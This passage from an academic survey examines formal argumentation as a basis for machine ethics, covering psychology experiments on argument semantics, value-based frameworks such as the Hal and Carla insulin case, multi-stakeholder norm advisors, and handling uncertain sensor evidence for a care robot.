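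Fox describes programs that work this way. CAPSULE helps general practitioners choose drugs by collecting the reasons for and against each one, such as a low price or a bad interaction with something the patient already takes, and ranking the drugs by the ratio of pros to cons. In a controlled study, doctors who used it agreed with experts 70% more often and missed a cheaper but equally effective drug half as often. RAGs assesses whether a woman is likely to carry a gene for a disease such as breast cancer. It gives each risk factor in her family history a weight of 1, 2 or 3 and adds them up. In a test, it classified all 50 families the same way as the leading statistical software.

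Bayesians, who represent all degrees of belief as probabilities, have good replies. One can estimate a probability without knowing it precisely, or use a range. And weighing reasons involves numbers anyway. If the pieces of evidence $e_i$ are independent of each other both when a hypothesis $H$ is true and when it is false, Bayes' theorem turns into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\neg H \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(e_i \mid H)}{P(e_i \mid \neg H)} .$$

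Each piece of evidence adds a fixed weight for or against $H$. RAGs does much the same with rough whole numbers, so a Bayesian can regard it as a simple approximation to the statistical software, which was also the standard of comparison in the test. CAPSULE counts the reasons, giving each one equal weight. That may be good enough for choosing between similar drugs, but it would be dangerous if one of the reasons were a fatal allergy.

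Fox has a stronger case about what happens before any calculation. Dennis Lindley, a prominent Bayesian, told decision makers to begin by listing the possible actions, but said there was no scientific advice on how to do it. Working out the options is a large part of everyday medicine, and reasons help with that.

None of this supports Dung's semantics in particular. CAPSULE and RAGs count or add up reasons, whereas an ordinary extension does not depend on how many there are. The programs' success is evidence that explicit reasons are useful in practice, but it does not show how a reasoner should combine them.

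### Whether human reasoning is argument

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that human reasoning evolved for arguing. As Modgil summarizes their theory, listeners protect themselves against being misled by examining the reasons for a claim and looking for counter-arguments before accepting it, so speakers who want to be believed learn to supply reasons. The theory accounts for the well-known tendency of people thinking alone to look for support for what they already believe and overlook the case against it, which is a poor way to find the truth but good preparation for a debate. Groups should do better if their members want the right answer, because the members criticize one another. Modgil reports that the experimental evidence Mercier and Sperber review supports this.

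Kakas and Michael (2016), in *Cognitive Systems*, draw on such work to conclude that "argument is native to human reasoning". They cite experiments in which mock jurors reached a verdict and then heard an alternative. Almost all quickly found arguments against the alternative and strengthened their original case. They also recommend the grounded extension as the natural choice for software that helps people with everyday decisions.

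The jurors are weak support for that recommendation because they were defending a verdict they had already reached. Dung's theory requires a reasoner to answer every attack on an argument, including those others have missed, and to give the argument up if any attack can't be answered. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people do this badly on their own. Their theory is a better reason to build machines that argue with people than to build machines that think like one person. The theory also leaves a lot of common sense unexplained. On Kakas and Michael's own account of the research, people often reason about a conclusion that some quicker mental process has already suggested. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a penguin doesn't usually need a debate to stop believing that she flies.

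Kakas has since made larger claims. In *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, Kakas (2025) proposes Aristotle's "dialectic argument" as the foundation for a theory of human reasoning and intelligence in general. Kakas also has a commercial interest in the idea, as a co-founder of Argument Theory, a company in Paris. *Trends in Argumentation Logic* (Almpani, Lisanyuk and Schumann, 2022) introduces a collection in which Kakas calls formal logic a "special boundary case" of argumentation.

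### Classical logic as a debate

*Argumentation Logic* is an attempt to make this last claim precise. Kakas, Toni and Mancarella, in *Argumentation for Propositional Logic and Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, begin with the ordinary rules of proof and remove proof by contradiction, in which one supposes something, derives a contradiction and concludes the opposite. They put a debate in its place:

1. An argument consists of the premises plus some suppositions.
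2. One argument attacks another if the two together lead to a contradiction without the use of proof by contradiction.
3. A reasoner can answer an attack by supposing the opposite of something the attacker supposes.
4. A sentence follows from the premises if the reasoner can defend supposing it but cannot defend supposing its negation.

Suppose the robot knows that the patient cannot be in the garden while the door is bolted, and that the door cannot be unbolted. If someone assumes that she is in the garden, an opponent can attack by assuming that the door is bolted. The only defence is to assume that the door is unbolted, which the premises rule out. The defence fails, so she is not in the garden. A classical logician would prove the same thing by contradiction.

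If the premises are consistent, everything that follows from them in Argumentation Logic also follows in classical logic, but some classical conclusions do not follow in Argumentation Logic. For example, classical logic derives "if it is raining, the moon is made of cheese" from "it is not raining", and Argumentation Logic does not. Most people would call that an improvement, but it means this version does not recover all of classical logic. Kakas and Michael nevertheless say that argumentation can capture classical reasoning as mathematicians use it.

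The logic handles the penguin example badly. In this example, the rules about Tweety are that birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. If Tweety were a penguin, she would both fly and not fly, so it follows in the logic that she is not a penguin, even without any facts about her. Adding the fact that she does not fly leaves this conclusion unchanged, although being a penguin would explain it. Adding the fact that she is a penguin makes the premises contradict each other directly, a case that the basic definition of what follows excludes.

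Kakas and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive and suggest fixing it with priorities, ranking the rule about penguins above the rule about birds. Their unification of classical and everyday reasoning therefore still needs the ranking that other systems need, and they leave open how priorities would combine with reasoning by contradiction. Their illustration also seems to contain an error. They write that the strongest part of the premises would then entail that Tweety is a penguin. But that part includes only the premises that penguins are birds, that penguins do not fly and that Tweety does not fly, which would all be true if Tweety were a tortoise. The conclusion does not follow in Argumentation Logic either, because by their own theorem anything that follows there from consistent premises also follows classically.

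### Losing a conclusion by adding a premise

In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne published experiments suggesting that people reason non-monotonically. One group of college students read sentences like "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write", and 96% of them concluded that she would study late. A second group read the same sentences plus "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library". Only 38% of them drew the conclusion, although it still follows in classical logic. Psychologists call this the *suppression effect*.

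A third group read about an alternative reason for studying late, such as having a textbook to read. They still drew the valid conclusion, but they made fewer fallacious inferences, such as concluding from her studying late that she must have an essay. In the group that read about the library's opening hours, *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) reports that 54% made this mistake. A further 63% made the related mistake of concluding from the lack of an essay that she would not study late. (Many students made both, so the figures overlap.)

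*Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) models these answers as the outcome of arguments. The answers depend heavily on whether a person takes a condition to be sufficient, necessary or both. The library must be open for her to study there, so mentioning this necessary condition suggests an argument that she might not study late. The model also distinguishes people who predict what will happen from people who try to explain what has happened. This lets it account for disagreement within a group as well as differences between groups.

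The suppression effect is good evidence that everyday reasoning is defeasible. It is weaker evidence for argumentation, because *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* reproduces the suppression of the fallacies with a different non-monotonic logic. The argumentation model also allows a good deal of choice in how people read the sentences, which makes a good fit to the data less convincing.

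### How far a defended argument recovers

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested Dung's theory more directly. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and showed them short arguments such as these:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
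- B: The battery has just been changed today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the battery has not been changed.

Participants rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Over six sets of arguments, the average was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after B and 5.2 after C. Reinstatement therefore happens but is incomplete, whereas in all of Dung's semantics A is accepted after C just as it was before B.

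Rahwan and colleagues suggest that participants had been ignoring their own doubts about the arguments out of politeness, and that hearing one objection made them think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this explanation in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, and their results do not fit it well. They recruited three groups of 130 people and excluded those who did not finish. The first group repeated the original experiment, and their average rating fell from 5.61 for A alone to 5.21 after B and C. The second group saw all three arguments at once, so no objection could surprise them, but their average was no higher, at 5.12. The third group first read the general rules behind the arguments, which should have made them think of objections from the start. They gave higher ratings throughout, and their ratings still dropped between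 the two stages.

A simpler explanation is that C does not fully defeat B. Rahwan and colleagues asked 18 other people to rate the conclusion of B, and C lowered the rating only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true". Someone who still sees an even chance that the battery works should be less sure that the car will halt than they were before hearing B. On this reading, the participants were reasonable, and the formal model was too crude because it treats every successful attack as total.

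Participants may also have understood the attacks differently from the experimenters. Rahwan and colleagues meant B to attack A, but not A to attack B. But a battery not working is also a reason to doubt that someone has just changed it. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed these arguments to 27 students and 14 experts on argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts treated the attacks as one-way. If the attacks run in both directions, the theory no longer predicts that a sceptical reasoner accepts A.

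### Which semantics people follow

Different semantics can give different results when arguments attack each other in a circle. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, give an example in which Bob says that Alice is at the library and Charles says that she is at home. Such a conflict matters more when something else depends on it, as in the case of the evening pill, where two conflicting reports both supported keeping the pillbox locked. The preferred extensions include that conclusion, but the grounded extension does not.

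Rahwan and colleagues gave arguments with this structure to some of the 47 participants in a second study. In one example, the original argument is challenged on the grounds that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. There are two conflicting objections to this challenge, that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Together they restored confidence in the original argument as much as a single objection did. This result favours preferred extensions over the grounded one.

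Cramer and Guillaume were more careful in their main experiment, with 130 students in Luxembourg. They had first checked that most people saw the attacks as intended, and they let participants discuss the arguments in small groups before giving a final answer. Where the two semantics differ, all the answers about scientific publications agreed with the preferred extensions, while for news reports 67.5% agreed with the preferred extensions and 27.5% with the grounded extension. Some participants may have drawn on what they knew about the world, since one report claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion.

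The same study included three arguments that attack each other in a circle. For example, a nurse, a patient and a neighbour might each call the next one unreliable, but all say that the patient has had her pill. No set containing one of these reports can defend itself, so the grounded and preferred extensions leave open whether she has had it. *CF2 semantics* drops the requirement of self-defence. It divides the graph into clusters of arguments that attack each other in circles, chooses as many arguments as possible from each cluster without a conflict, and discards whatever the chosen arguments attack in later clusters. It therefore concludes that the patient has had her pill, whichever report it chooses. Where the semantics differed, 56% of answers agreed with CF2, 12% with the other two and 32% with none of them, but only 25 students saw this case.

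A later study by the same researchers, *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019), used larger graphs. In it, 61 students looked for buried treasure on an imaginary island where some of the islanders lie. Helped by a diagram of the attacks, they had to accept, reject or leave undecided arguments such as "Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy". The 12 graphs contained 60 arguments in all, and each student saw half of the graphs. The table shows how often the semantics matched the students' answers.

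| Semantics | All 61 students | 27 students who departed from the grounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |

The good result for the grounded extension is less impressive than it looks, because the grounded extension leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" every time would have matched it in 80% of cases, and Cramer and Guillaume think 22 of the students followed roughly this strategy. The 27 students in the last column were also fairly consistent but took more risks, and CF2 fits their answers best.

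CF2 failed on one graph, which contained a circle of six arguments. Only 33% of the 27 students gave the answer CF2 predicts, while 60% gave the one predicted by preferred semantics. *SCF2* (2019) presents a semantics that matches the majority's answer on this graph too. The change is not arbitrary, since the six-argument circle was already a known problem for CF2, but a good fit to new data would be more convincing than a fit to these students' answers.

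Other experiments also had mixed results. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, found that people's judgments agreed with the formal theory in most but not all cases. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, question several of researchers' assumptions about people who argue, including that they revise their views whenever they receive correct new information and that "accepted", "rejected" and "undecided" cover all their attitudes. They favour models that include degrees of belief and allow arguments to support as well as attack each other. People follow the broad pattern of attack and defence, but no single semantics describes everyone's reasoning.

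### From how people reason to how they should

Some researchers have used these experiments to defend particular semantics. For example, the incomplete recovery of argument A seems to support systems that rank an argument lower if anything attacks it, even when another argument defeats the attacker. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that the experiments only compare the same argument before and after an attack, while the principle also applies to rankings of different arguments. They also object to inferring so quickly how people should reason from how they do, since people are known to reason badly about probabilities and nobody thinks this refutes probability theory.

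CF2 shows that a semantics can describe people's reasoning well and still violate a rationality postulate. Cramer and Guillaume point out that combining CF2 with a system like ASPIC+ violates closure, the postulate that failed in the case of John, the married bachelor. If the semantics that best describes people allows this, a designer should instead choose one that satisfies closure.

Persuading people can also differ from reasoning well. Since answering an objection never fully restores people's confidence in an argument, Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a machine arguing with people may do better not to raise the objection, even if it has an answer. This is sound advice for winning an argument, but a care robot manipulates the daughter if it tells her about the alarm and leaves out the doubts about the sensor to make its case more convincing.

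Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues still see a role for psychology. Prakken, one of the three, has argued that a theory of good reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people, so that they can live up to it without too much difficulty. This seems to be the best case for argumentation in ethics. The daughter has to be able to see that the robot stayed silent because the sensor was broken, and to say what is wrong with that reason if she disagrees. She does not have to compute a grounded extension in her head.

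These experiments hardly address how people handle conflicting duties. Their arguments are mostly about car batteries, enzymes and treasure. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues included one moral example, an argument that we should ban animal testing because animals have a right to be left unharmed. The attacking argument is that animals are too unlike humans to have such a right, and the defending argument is based on the similarities. Participants' ratings followed the same pattern as for the other examples. But the dispute is over whether animals have the right at all, and nobody had to decide what to do when two genuine duties conflict.

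## Arguments about what to do: values and several parties

The care robot's rule d2 goes directly from a fact (the patient has fallen) to a duty (the robot ought to call her daughter). It does not include what the call would achieve, so a critic who thinks the call is pointless because the daughter lives on another continent has nothing in the rule to dispute.

In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon prefer to have a machine work out what it ought to do from the reasons for doing it. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that people settle serious moral questions by thinking hard about the particular situation, and only afterwards turn the answer into a principle so that they don't have to repeat the reasoning next time. On this view, d2 is a result of moral reasoning, and an agent should be able to go back to that reasoning.

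### A scheme for proposing an action

Atkinson and Bench-Capon give arguments for an action five parts:

| Part | The care robot's argument |
|---|---|
| current circumstances R | the patient has fallen |
| action A | call her daughter |
| new circumstances S | the daughter knows about the fall and drives over |
| goal G | the patient gets help |
| value V | safety |

The argument is that in circumstances R one should do action A, because A leads to state S, which achieves goal G, which promotes value V. The state, goal and value are separate because people can agree on one and differ on the next. Much of what the call brings about, such as the daughter's ruined evening, is not part of the goal. An insurer might share the goal of getting the patient help, but because it values saving on hospital bills.

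Such an argument is only presumptive. It stands until somebody asks a *critical question* about it that has no good answer. The philosopher Douglas Walton, whose scheme they extended, had four of these questions, and their version has sixteen. Atkinson (2005), in *What Should We Do?*, sorts the resulting attacks into a few groups, which for the robot might look like this:

- Denying a premise: she has not fallen, or the daughter would not come.
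- Alternatives: a neighbour would get there sooner.
- Side effects: the call will frighten the daughter.
- Interference: the call will tie up the line when the robot needs it for an ambulance.
- Impossibility: the telephone is dead.

The original four rules covered almost none of this. The questions are still limited by the agent's model of what its actions lead to. Atkinson and Bench-Capon take this model from a diagram of the possible states of the world and the actions that lead from one to another. If the designer left the frightened daughter out of the diagram, the agent will produce no arguments about her.

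### Attacks that depend on the audience

Some disagreements would remain no matter how many critical questions were asked. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon imagines two people arguing about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes this because they think society should reward enterprise. Each can accept that the other has a point, but neither will change their position, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

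Bench-Capon therefore adds values to Dung's graphs. Every argument $X$ gets a value $val(X)$, which accepting the argument would promote or protect. An *audience* is a ranking of the values, or loosely the person who holds it. For a given audience,

$$X \text{ defeats } Y \iff X \text{ attacks } Y \text{ and the audience does not rank } val(Y) \text{ above } val(X).$$

This has the same form as ASPIC+'s rule for defeat, but an argument's strength now comes from its value, and several people can evaluate the same graph, each with their own ranking of values. If they reach different verdicts, they can see which values they disagree about. Statements of fact get the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, because the facts don't depend on what people choose to care about.

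Ranking the values also breaks most of the deadlocks that arise with the grounded extension. If arguments attack each other in a circle and do not all share one value, at least one of them attacks an argument with a more important value. That attack fails, which breaks the circle. Bench-Capon shows that if every circle of attacks involves more than one value, a ranking gives exactly one preferred extension, and it isn't empty.

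A value-based framework considers only the order of the values, so no amount of a lower value can ever outweigh a higher one. If safety ranks above privacy, a tiny gain in safety justifies a camera in the patient's bathroom. This is the opposite of the fault Ross found in Moore's theory, which he said would let a single extra unit of good justify breaking a promise. Atkinson's thesis discusses degrees to which an action promotes a value, which would help, but someone would have to specify those degrees.

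### Hal, Carla and the insulin

The standard test case comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon die without some. Carla, also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter. Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take it but should compensate her. George Christie replied that Hal may take it even if he is penniless, since nobody should die because of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal can't have a duty to pay even when he has the money.

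Bench-Capon first analysed the case with the values of life and property. In a simple version there are four arguments:

- *take*: Hal may take the insulin to save his life (life).
- *hers*: He may not, because it belongs to Carla (property).
- *pay*: If he pays for it, he respects her property (property).
- *poor*: He need not pay, because nobody should die of poverty (life).

Each argument attacks the one before it:

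$$\text{poor} \to \text{pay} \to \text{hers} \to \text{take}$$

If the audience ranks life above property, *hers* cannot defeat *take*, so Hal may take the insulin, and *poor* defeats *pay*, so he owes nothing. If it ranks property above life, *poor* cannot defeat *pay*, and *pay* defeats *hers*, so Hal may still take the insulin, but only because he will pay. Bench-Capon calls an argument like *take*, which survives under every ranking, *objectively acceptable*, and one like *pay*, which survives under some, *subjectively acceptable*.

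"Objectively" is a strong word here, because one more argument can change the result. If Hal has no money, his lack of money defeats *pay*, and an audience that puts property first will then let him die.

If Carla also needs the insulin to live, the value of life supports an argument against *take* as well as *take* itself. An attack between arguments that promote the same value always succeeds, so no ranking of life and property can save *take*. To defend it, Hal has to show that Carla can replace what he took, perhaps because he will pay for it. Compensation then protects her life as well as her property, and Christie's point about poverty does not answer this argument for compensation.

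To compare one life with another, Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach each value to a person. They also replace property with freedom, the ability to act, which a person loses on running out of money. They assume that anybody's life ranks above that same person's freedom, and consider five rankings that Hal might have:

- Equal: both lives rank level, above both people's freedom.
- Self-interested: his life, her life, his freedom, her freedom.
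- Selfish: his life, his freedom, her life, her freedom.
- Noble: her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom.
- Sacrificial: her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom.

What he should do also depends on who can afford more insulin. (He has no time to buy any himself before he needs it.)

| Hal's ranking | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
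| equal | leave it | take it | take it and pay | take it, paying is optional |
| self-interested | take it | take it | take it and pay | take it, don't pay |
| selfish | take it | take it | take it, don't pay | take it, don't pay |
| noble | leave it | take it | take it and pay | take it and pay |
| sacrificial | leave it | leave it | take it only if he pays | take it only if he pays |

If only Hal has money, Carla will die unless he pays, so every ranking of values except the selfish one requires him to compensate her. If both have money, the only question is who ends up poorer, and treating them equally cannot settle it.

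Hal knows what is in his own pocket but not what is in Carla's. Atkinson and Bench-Capon hold that an action is justified only if it is right in every situation he might be in. So if he has money, he should take the insulin and pay. If he has none, no action is sure to be right, and they call taking the insulin excusable. This reasoning depends only on which situations are possible, though a later version of the case adds probabilities. Under a law against taking insulin without paying, a penniless Hal would die even when Carla could easily buy more. A law that allows him to take it but requires him to pay if he can, which is close to Coleman's position, leads to a good outcome in all four situations, though it favours Carla when both have money.

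The moral verdicts depend heavily on the ranking of values, as the table shows, but they also depend on the choice of values and attacks. When freedom replaces property, breaking into somebody's house counts for nothing in itself, and only the bill for new insulin counts against it. The choice of attacks matters when neither Hal nor Carla has money. The verdict is then that Hal, treating both lives equally, should leave the insulin and die. This can't come from the ranking, which puts the two lives level. It comes from the fact that the argument from Carla's life attacks the argument from Hal's, but not the reverse. If the attack ran both ways, there would be two preferred extensions, and Hal could either take the insulin or leave it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the two outcomes as equally good when they discuss legislation. One could defend the one-way attack on the grounds that killing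 is worse than letting die, but that is a substantial moral claim that doesn't appear in the list of values.

### Rankings as character

Words like "selfish" and "noble" describe people, and Bench-Capon later developed this idea in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (2019), which compares three ways of building a machine that behaves ethically. The designer can give the machine rules, most simply by deleting the forbidden actions from its list of options. The designer can instead give it a function that scores outcomes and have it search ahead like a chess program, or give it a ranking of values and have it evaluate arguments. Bench-Capon presents this last method as a way to implement virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Plato, Aristotle and Confucius in which good actions are those that exemplify virtues.

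Bench-Capon proposes that virtues and vices are preferences, and describes them using Maslow's levels of need, which run from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. Selfish people put their own less basic needs above other people's more basic ones, while altruistic people put those more basic needs first. Sacrificial people give up something more basic so that somebody else can have something less basic, which is more than morality requires.

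Bench-Capon tries this out on Aesop's fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who plays and has no food when winter comes. Playing is imprudent if the grasshopper is risking starvation, and selfish if it plans to live off the ant. The ant's choice is harder. Altruism is a reason to share, but justice is a reason to refuse, because nobody will work if idleness goes unpunished. A tolerant ant would overlook a first offence. Bench-Capon thinks either justice or a limited tolerance is defensible, so the theory does not determine how to rank the virtues.

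The strongest argument for value-based programs is that they can explain what went wrong. Suppose a chess program playing for a team takes a safe draw when the team needed a win. A program that follows rules can report that it broke none, and one that maximizes a score can report the score. A value-based program can produce the argument for playing on and show that this argument lost because the program ranked its own record above the team's result. People recognize that as selfishness and know how to criticize it. The daughter could criticize the care robot in the same terms if it had ranked the company's costs above her mother's safety.

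Bench-Capon admits that the method gives a thin account of virtue. The designer supplies the virtues and their order, and the machine only has to behave as a good person would. Aristotle's virtuous person also has practical wisdom, which includes recognizing whether a particular case calls for generosity or firmness. A fixed ranking can't provide this, although arguments about the particular case partly compensate. The method is also less distinctive than its name suggests, since the program still works out and evaluates the consequences of each action. Bench-Capon calls it somewhat like consequentialism, with the criteria made explicit.

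### When the parties disagree

So far there has been one ranking at a time. The care robot has to deal with a patient, a daughter, a manufacturer and the law, and they may all rank things differently. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) considers groups whose members each have their own audience. Taking a vote on the values seems natural, but it can fail in a way that has been familiar since the eighteenth century. Suppose three people rank safety, privacy and company as follows:

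| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient | privacy | safety | company |
| daughter | safety | company | privacy |
| nurse | company | privacy | safety |

Two of the three prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to company, and two prefer company to privacy. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so there is no group ranking to give the robot.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, reject majority rule for moral questions. Their system gives each party a stand-in made up of that party's norms. These norms include obligations, permissions, and rules about what counts as what, such as a signature counting as a contract. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that stand-ins are needed because a machine may have to decide too quickly to message everybody and wait for replies.

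In the main example, a smart speaker has picked up signs of a serious danger to society. The parties have these norms:

- The law: the speaker should comply with the law, and anyone doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- The user: the speaker should protect its users' privacy, and it should report serious dangers.
- The manufacturer: when there is a danger, the speaker should collect data without asking permission. Also, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

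Liao and colleagues look for a recommendation in stages and can stop as soon as the dilemmas disappear. They begin by evaluating each party's arguments separately. Here the three parties recommend three incompatible things, so the system goes on to resolve the conflict:

| Stage | What changes | What the speaker could do |
|---|---|---|
| pool the arguments | attacks between different parties' arguments | collect data and report; or protect privacy |
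| combine the norms | new arguments that use several parties' norms | comply with the law and the GDPR and report; or collect data and report; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| rank the parties | some attacks disappear or change direction | comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

Pooling the arguments helps a little: the argument for complying with the law is ruled out, because each of the remaining options includes an argument that defeats it. Combining the norms then makes matters worse. Together, the manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR produce a new argument that this speaker must comply with the GDPR, which neither party could build alone. This new argument attacks the argument for collecting data, so the argument for complying with the law is no longer ruled out, and three options remain.

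Combining the parties' norms can also settle what to do without ranking the parties. In a second version of the example, a permission not to protect privacy replaces the law's norm about the GDPR. Permissions override duties in this system because they represent exceptions, so the combined norms leave only one option, to comply with the law and report the danger.

In the main version, the advisor ranks the parties by its own rules, which depend on the context. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. The law also outranks the user when there is a danger, but otherwise the user outranks the law. These rules give the verdict in the table's last row, in which the speaker reports the danger and does not protect the user's privacy.

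That verdict depends almost entirely on the rule about danger. If the user outranked the law in dangerous situations too, the speaker would protect privacy, comply with the GDPR and report nothing. Liao and colleagues say that the source of the priorities depends on the domain, and assume that the designer has them. The system is therefore given the answer to the hardest moral question in the example. The example also stipulates that complying with the law conflicts with protecting privacy, although the GDPR is itself a privacy law.

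If people have to identify the sensitive situations and supply the priorities in advance, they might as well write down the answers. Liao and colleagues reply that the parties can change over a machine's lifetime. If each party's norms are kept separate, an engineer can add or remove a party and see which party supported which decision. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the system is more useful for keeping track of a moral agreement than for reaching one.

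In an earlier design, whether a smart home calls the police can depend on how it compares sets of values. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The law's norms favour telling the police, while the family's and the manufacturer's norms oppose it. Each side's arguments carry several values, which the system compares using a ranking with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Under the democratic principle, which here amounts to comparing each side's highest-ranked value, the side for telling the police wins because it has legality, and the house calls the police. Under the elitist principle, which here amounts to comparing each side's lowest-ranked value, the sides tie because both include health.

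### One person's reason at a time

Ranking the parties can let the manufacturer's most trivial objection override the user's most serious one. The framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, based on Scanlon's contractualism, compares individual reasons instead. A reason must concern the interests of the person who gives it, and anybody in the same position must be able to give it. The daughter can object that she would want to know about a fall, but not that the fall hurt her mother, since only her mother can raise that objection.

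Each person gives each value a weight for the matter in question, and a reason enters the debate only if its weight reaches a threshold. Values therefore also decide which arguments exist, whereas a value-based framework starts with a given set of arguments and uses values only to decide which attacks succeed. An argument for or against the action normally contains one moral reason from one person. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend treating everything else in the argument as an axiom, so that the debate is about what matters and not about what happened.

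Their example is a household machine that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. Another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, is talking to the machine, which has to decide whether to reveal the secret. The threshold is 2, and the weights are:

| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| privacy | 3 | 1 |
| autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The smoker owns the information and is not the one receiving it, which gives a privacy argument against telling, with weight 3. The partner would receive the information and could use it to make better choices, which gives an autonomy argument for telling, with weight 2. The partner's concern for privacy falls below the threshold. The smoker's concern for autonomy reaches it but produces no argument, because the rule about autonomy applies only to the person who receives the information. The two arguments rebut each other, and the privacy argument is stronger,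 so the machine keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to telling, that consent would have undercut the privacy argument, and the machine could have told the partner.

Suppose the smoker has ten relatives who would each like to know, all with weight 2. The machine still keeps the secret, because 3 is more than 2 and the method doesn't add the twos together. This seems right for a cigarette. Not adding weights protects individuals from majorities with minor complaints, which is a large part of contractualism's appeal. It is much harder to accept when the reasons are almost equally serious. If one person would lose a hand and a thousand others would each lose a finger, a machine using this method saves the hand. If one life is at stake on one side and five on the other, the weights are equal, the arguments defeat each other, and the grounded extension contains neither. Scanlon thought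 that numbers could break a tie between equally serious claims. The framework has no such step, and adding one would improve it.

The weights also cause problems. Comparing the smoker's 3 with the partner's 2 assumes that both people use the same scale, and someone who cares deeply about everything would win every argument. People could also exaggerate on purpose, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge. They expect designers would usually assign the weights in practice or infer them from the context. This prevents deliberate exaggeration, but it returns the moral judgment to the designer, who also set the priorities in the other systems.

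In the care robot case, safety and privacy are both the patient's own interests, so the conflict is largely within one person. If the framework uses her weights, a patient who cares more about being left alone than about being picked up quickly can have her way, whereas the original ranking of d2 above d3 overruled her. (This stretches Scanlon's theory, which is about what people owe to each other.) Keeping facts out of the debate also means the robot doesn't have to compare the reliability of a sensor with the importance of a request. But the alarm might have been false, and the robot cannot treat the fall as an axiom until something has established that the patient fell.

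## When the facts are uncertain

The care robot's only evidence that the patient has fallen is an alarm, and alarms are sometimes false. Researchers have proposed several ways to represent this kind of uncertainty, which differ mainly in how much a designer has to know before using them.

### Taking things for granted

The least demanding method is to assume that everything is normal, as assumption-based argumentation does when it assumes "the sensor works". This produces a verdict but doesn't indicate how sure the robot should be. Hunter accepts that relying on general rules in this way leads to some mistakes, since a reasoner may not know all the exceptions.

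An assumption doesn't reflect how carefully anyone has checked it, so the robot treats a sensor that passed a test this morning the same as one that nobody has tested for two years.

An undercutter, such as the robot's argument C, requires some positive evidence against a source, such as an error code. The robot either accepts C and ignores the alarm, or rejects C and gives the alarm full weight. This is right for a sensor that somebody has unplugged, but wrong for one that gives a false alarm every month or so, which a sensible person would still listen to with less confidence.

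### Arguments that may or may not exist

The robot can also keep both possibilities open. An *incomplete argumentation framework* separates the arguments that are certainly present from those that may be absent, and *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) does the same for attacks. Each way of settling the doubts gives an ordinary graph, called a *completion*. If the robot is sure of A and B but not of C, there are two:

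| Completion | Grounded extension | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| without C | {A} | call |
| with C | {B, C} | do not call |

So calling is possibly right but not necessarily right. This doesn't settle whether the robot should call now, but it does show that testing the sensor could change the verdict. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) uses incomplete frameworks to represent an agent's uncertainty about its environment. If a verdict is the same in every completion, resolving the uncertainty cannot change it. For example, if a camera showed the patient on the floor, the robot would have an argument for calling that does not depend on the sensor, and it could call without testing anything.

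Whether one uncertain argument is present often depends on whether another is. If the robot doubts rule d1, it has to doubt both the sub-argument that the patient has fallen and the whole of A. Marking the two as uncertain independently would allow a completion that contains A but not its sub-argument. *Dependencies* exclude such completions with conditions like "if A is present, so is its sub-argument" or "these two arguments are never both present".

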